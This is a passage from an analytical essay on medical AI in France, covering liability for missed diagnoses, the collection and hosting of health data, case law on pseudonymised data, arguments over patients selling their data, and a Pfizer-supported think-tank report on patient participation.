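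Cayol is convincing on legal personality. A program has no money, so someone would have to fund or insure it, and the law can make that person liable directly. Strict liability and a compensation fund are harder to dismiss, and the best objection is that they would treat similar patients unfairly. If two patients with the same nodule were wrongly cleared, one by a careful radiologist working alone and the other by a radiologist using an AI tool, only the second would get compensation. Strict liability for operators might also discourage hospitals from using a tool that finds more tumours than it misses.

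That reply works as long as a radiologist really reads the scan, because a court can then judge the radiologist's care. It gets weaker as the reading becomes a formality. Once most radiologists defer to the tool, a court that asks what a careful colleague would have done will mostly find that the colleague would have deferred too.

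## Health data and the patient's part in developing medical AI

Developers need records from a great many patients to build a program that reads scans or photographs. The most common method is supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that people have already labelled, such as photographs of moles marked harmless or cancerous. In a survey by Hub France IA, an association that promotes the use of AI, 60% of suppliers reported using this method (*Rapport d'analyse détaillée*, 2026).

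Even a large collection of photographs can be too small. If one photograph in 100 shows a melanoma and one in 20 comes from a person with dark skin, a set of 10,000 contains about 100 melanomas but only about five on dark skin. The developers must also set some photographs aside to test the program.

At the end of her 2024 talk, Morlet-Haïdara called the massive use of data indispensable to AI. She said the French favour such use when it advances research, but she cited no poll.

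### How France collects health data

The main collection is the national health data system (SNDS), which Morlet-Haïdara describes as the largest medical and administrative database in the world. It combines health-insurance claims, hospital stays and causes of death for nearly the whole population. Most of the data come from billing, which limits their use for AI. The SNDS can show that a woman had a biopsy, but it doesn't include the photograph of her mole or the laboratory result.

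The state created the Health Data Hub in 2019 to add clinical data to the national health data system (SNDS) and give researchers a single point of access. The platform chose Microsoft as its host. Opponents feared that US authorities could order an American company to hand over French patients' data, wherever it was stored. In November 2020 the health minister promised to move the platform off Microsoft within two years, but this didn't happen. In the meantime, the national health insurer refused to copy the whole SNDS to the platform.

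Morlet-Haïdara therefore described the project in June 2024 as blocked by the choice of host, though still running in a reduced form through calls for projects and work on data warehouses. "Blocked" was a little strong, because in December 2023 the CNIL had authorised one research database on the Microsoft platform for three years. CESE (2025), the council that represents economic and social groups, called for a move by the end of 2025 to a French or European cloud beyond the reach of foreign law. In July 2025 the government began looking for an interim host. No source found so far shows whether the data have moved since.

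This collection doesn't require patients' agreement. Morlet-Haïdara speaks of presumed consent, meaning that patients can object, and points out that this only works if someone has informed them. The term is convenient but inexact, because silence isn't consent under the GDPR. The legal basis for the collection is instead the public interest, and the right to object is a separate protection that doesn't cover every use by public authorities.

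The European Health Data Space, still a proposal when she spoke, entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2025/327 on 26 March 2025. From March 2029, hospitals and other data holders will have to make most kinds of health data available for approved purposes, which include training and testing AI. Some kinds, such as genetic data, will follow in 2031. A company will apply to a public body for a permit and work on the data in a secure environment. Patients will be able to refuse without giving a reason, although national law may override a refusal for certain public purposes. The arrangement is roughly the same as France's.

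Until then, French projects depend on rules that Morlet-Haïdara considers very complex. A project needs a purpose in the public interest and an impact assessment. It must also either follow one of the CNIL's standard methodologies, which requires only a declaration, or get the CNIL's authorisation. She fears that this slows innovation.

Suppliers partly agree with her. In the Hub France IA survey, 51% of suppliers named access to data as a difficulty, but more named funding (60%) and access to the market (56%). Asked about regulation, 65% complained of the time certification takes and 46% of limited access to data. The respondents aren't a representative sample. Among users of AI, 62% saw data security and protection as an obstacle, so looser rules might reduce customers' trust in suppliers.

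### What changed for pseudonymised data

Morlet-Haïdara warned in 2024 that data-protection law still applies to pseudonymised data. These data have lost their direct identifiers, but someone with additional information, such as a list matching codes to names, can still link them to a person. Anonymised data fall outside the law because nobody can reasonably make that link.

That warning now needs a qualification. MedShake Studio's podcast *Tech Anatomy* interviewed her on 3 February 2026, and the episode's listing includes recent EU case law on pseudonymised data among the topics. The listing doesn't name the case, but it is very probably *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025.

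The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes, sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key. The Court held that whether coded data are personal data for the recipient depends on whether the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify people. But the Board could identify the commenters, so when it collected their comments, it should have told them that Deloitte might receive the comments.

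The case concerned the data rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does. If a hospital sends coded chest scans to an AI company and keeps the key, the hospital must still obey the GDPR and tell patients about the company. The GDPR may not apply to the company if it can't work out who the patients are. In that case, a patient who wants a scan erased can turn only to the hospital. Developers would be unwise to rely on this too much, since a rare disease and a few dates can be enough to identify someone.

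### Whether patients should be able to sell their data

If companies need the data, patients could ask for payment. Morlet-Haïdara finds this tempting but calls it a false good idea.

She argues that one person's data are worth very little, even though medical files do sell on the darknet. A company that paid €1 million for 500,000 records, for example, would pay €2 per patient. But according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Payer les données de santé, un tabou*, Roche bought the software company Flatiron in 2018 for $1.9 billion to obtain the histories of about 200,000 cancer patients, or some $10,000 each. That figure overstates what a patient could have charged, because Roche was also paying for a business that had put the histories into usable form. Still, someone with a rare cancer might get a substantial sum, so her premise is sound only for the average patient.

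She also argues that people who sell their data lose control over it, and that an insurer, bank or employer could then use it to discriminate against them. A contract could forbid such uses, but the seller would rarely find out if the buyer broke it. This is her most convincing argument, because the harm from being refused a mortgage far outweighs a €2 payment.

Her remaining argument is legal. The GDPR treats data as tied to the person and requires a specific purpose, so nobody could sell data for general use. People can also withdraw their consent at any time, so a buyer would never get the permanent control that a sale normally gives. Morlet-Haïdara concludes that the contract would be closer to a rental. This rules out a sale in the strict sense but leaves room for payment for limited use.

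Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Consentement, valorisation, souveraineté* takes the harder line that health data are an attribute of the person and no more saleable than an organ. Morlet-Haïdara wants a formal ban on selling them, and French law already comes close to one. Answering a doctor's question, the lawyer Geneste quotes article L. 1111-8 of the Public Health Code, which prohibits any paid transfer of health data that identify someone directly or indirectly, even with that person's agreement. The article is about hosting health data, and the rule seems aimed at whoever holds a patient's file. That may be why Morlet-Haïdara wanted a clearer rule for patients themselves, though her slides don't mention it.

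Defenders of data ownership, such as the think tank GenerationLibre, which proposed it in 2018, could start their reply from her own remark about rental. Musicians license songs, and a society collects small sums for thousands of them. A patients' society could do the same with medical records, negotiating the price, forbidding resale to insurers and paying for audits that no individual could afford. Withdrawing consent would end the licence for future use, which fits the GDPR, because withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. They could add that otherwise companies make money from the data while patients get nothing.

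This answers the point about small sums and much of the point about control. It works less well for AI, because a model keeps what it has learned from a record after the licence ends. Payment would also attract poorer patients more than richer ones, so the data could represent other patients badly. The useful part of the reply is collective bargaining, which patients could have without owning their data.

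Morlet-Haïdara considers it unfair that businesses trade in anonymised databases built from data that patients provided free of charge, and calls this a paradox. The ban on selling health data in article L. 1111-8 doesn't cover anonymised data, so a company can sell half a million anonymised records even though a patient can't sell their own. She adds that AI often develops outside data-protection law because of this trade.

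Some of the health data that companies sell as anonymous may not be. In September 2024 the CNIL fined Cegedim Santé, which makes software for doctors, €800,000 for processing health data without authorisation. The company had treated the patient records it supplied for studies as anonymous, but a code linked each patient's successive records, and the CNIL found that patients could be re-identified.

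Morlet-Haïdara mentions a possible tax on commercial data transactions, similar to the "Google tax" on large digital companies. She gives no rate and doesn't discuss who would receive the money. At 3%, the rate of the French digital tax, the €1 million sale above would raise €30,000, or six cents per patient. That could reasonably help fund public databases, but it would hardly compensate patients. The tax also wouldn't apply to a company that trained a model on its own data and sold only the program. The European Health Data Space doesn't solve these problems, since the fees it allows are meant to cover the cost of supplying data.

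### The Cercle P report and the 2026 interview

The interview covered a report by Cercle P, Morlet-Haïdara's think tank. Pfizer has supported Cercle P since 2016, according to the think tank's *Histoire de Maia*. In January 2025 Cercle P listed five members: Morlet-Haïdara; a patient who had founded a platform for chronic diseases; an oncologist who had founded the company PulseLife; the head of the company Tribun Health; and Anca Petre, who founded the podcast's production company and conducted the interview.

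One member of the group questioned another about the group's report. Pfizer France supported a companion episode, according to MedShake Studio's description of it, *Le role central du patient dans le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle*. Pfizer also has an interest in the subject because drug companies use health data in research and the group called in January 2025 for making such data easier to collect and share within a secure framework.

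No source found so far shows who wrote each part of the report. The group had organised its work around trust, participation and engagement, and three members presented the report in successive weeks. Morlet-Haïdara's episode covered participation, which suggests that she contributed most to that part.

The legislation largely supports her criticism that European rules protect patients without encouraging them to take part. Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned during an impact assessment, but only "where appropriate". Article 95 of the AI Act promotes stakeholder participation in design, but through voluntary codes of conduct, so a company can comply with both articles without ever speaking to a patient. According to MedShake Studio, the risks she discussed were distrust, tools that don't meet real needs, and devices that people stop using.

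She also discussed a finding that 45% of professionals don't tell their patients that they use AI. No source found so far gives the figure's origin or sample. It can't come from the Cercle P's survey of 35 patients' representatives, because no whole number of people out of 35 rounds to 45%. The group took other figures about professionals from a survey by PulseLife, so this one may come from there too. The 45% could refer to all professionals or only to those who use AI.

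Even if the figure is right, the 45% are not necessarily breaking the law, because the specific duty to inform patients covers only medical devices. In the Hub France IA survey, 51% of users applied AI to administration and documents and only 25% to diagnosis.

The interview discussed a shift from consent that patients merely go along with to treating data as a common good. The Health Data Hub (2026) similarly proposes a charter for involving citizens and a national consultation that could begin with default data donation, modelled on organ donation. France already uses much of the data unless patients object, so the consultation would mainly seek open public approval for a practice many people don't know about, and it wouldn't settle who should profit from the donation.

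The most practical proposal is to have communities of volunteer patients test AI tools, and to reach them through Mon espace santé, the national online health record open since 2022. Université Toulouse-Jean Jaurès' *Données numériques de santé* (2025) presents the record as a way to coordinate care and give patients more power, and as a formidable resource for research. The state created an account for everyone who didn't object, so the state could invite far more people than a patients' association can.

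Volunteers trying out a program that checks moles could tell its maker that the warning is frightening or that they can't photograph their own backs, but finding out whether it misses melanomas takes a proper study with biopsies. If the volunteers' own treatment depended on an uncertified program, the test would probably count as a clinical investigation, with an ethics review and formal consent. The volunteers would also tend to be people who are comfortable with online services. Many patients have never activated their account, so developers would have to look for them elsewhere.
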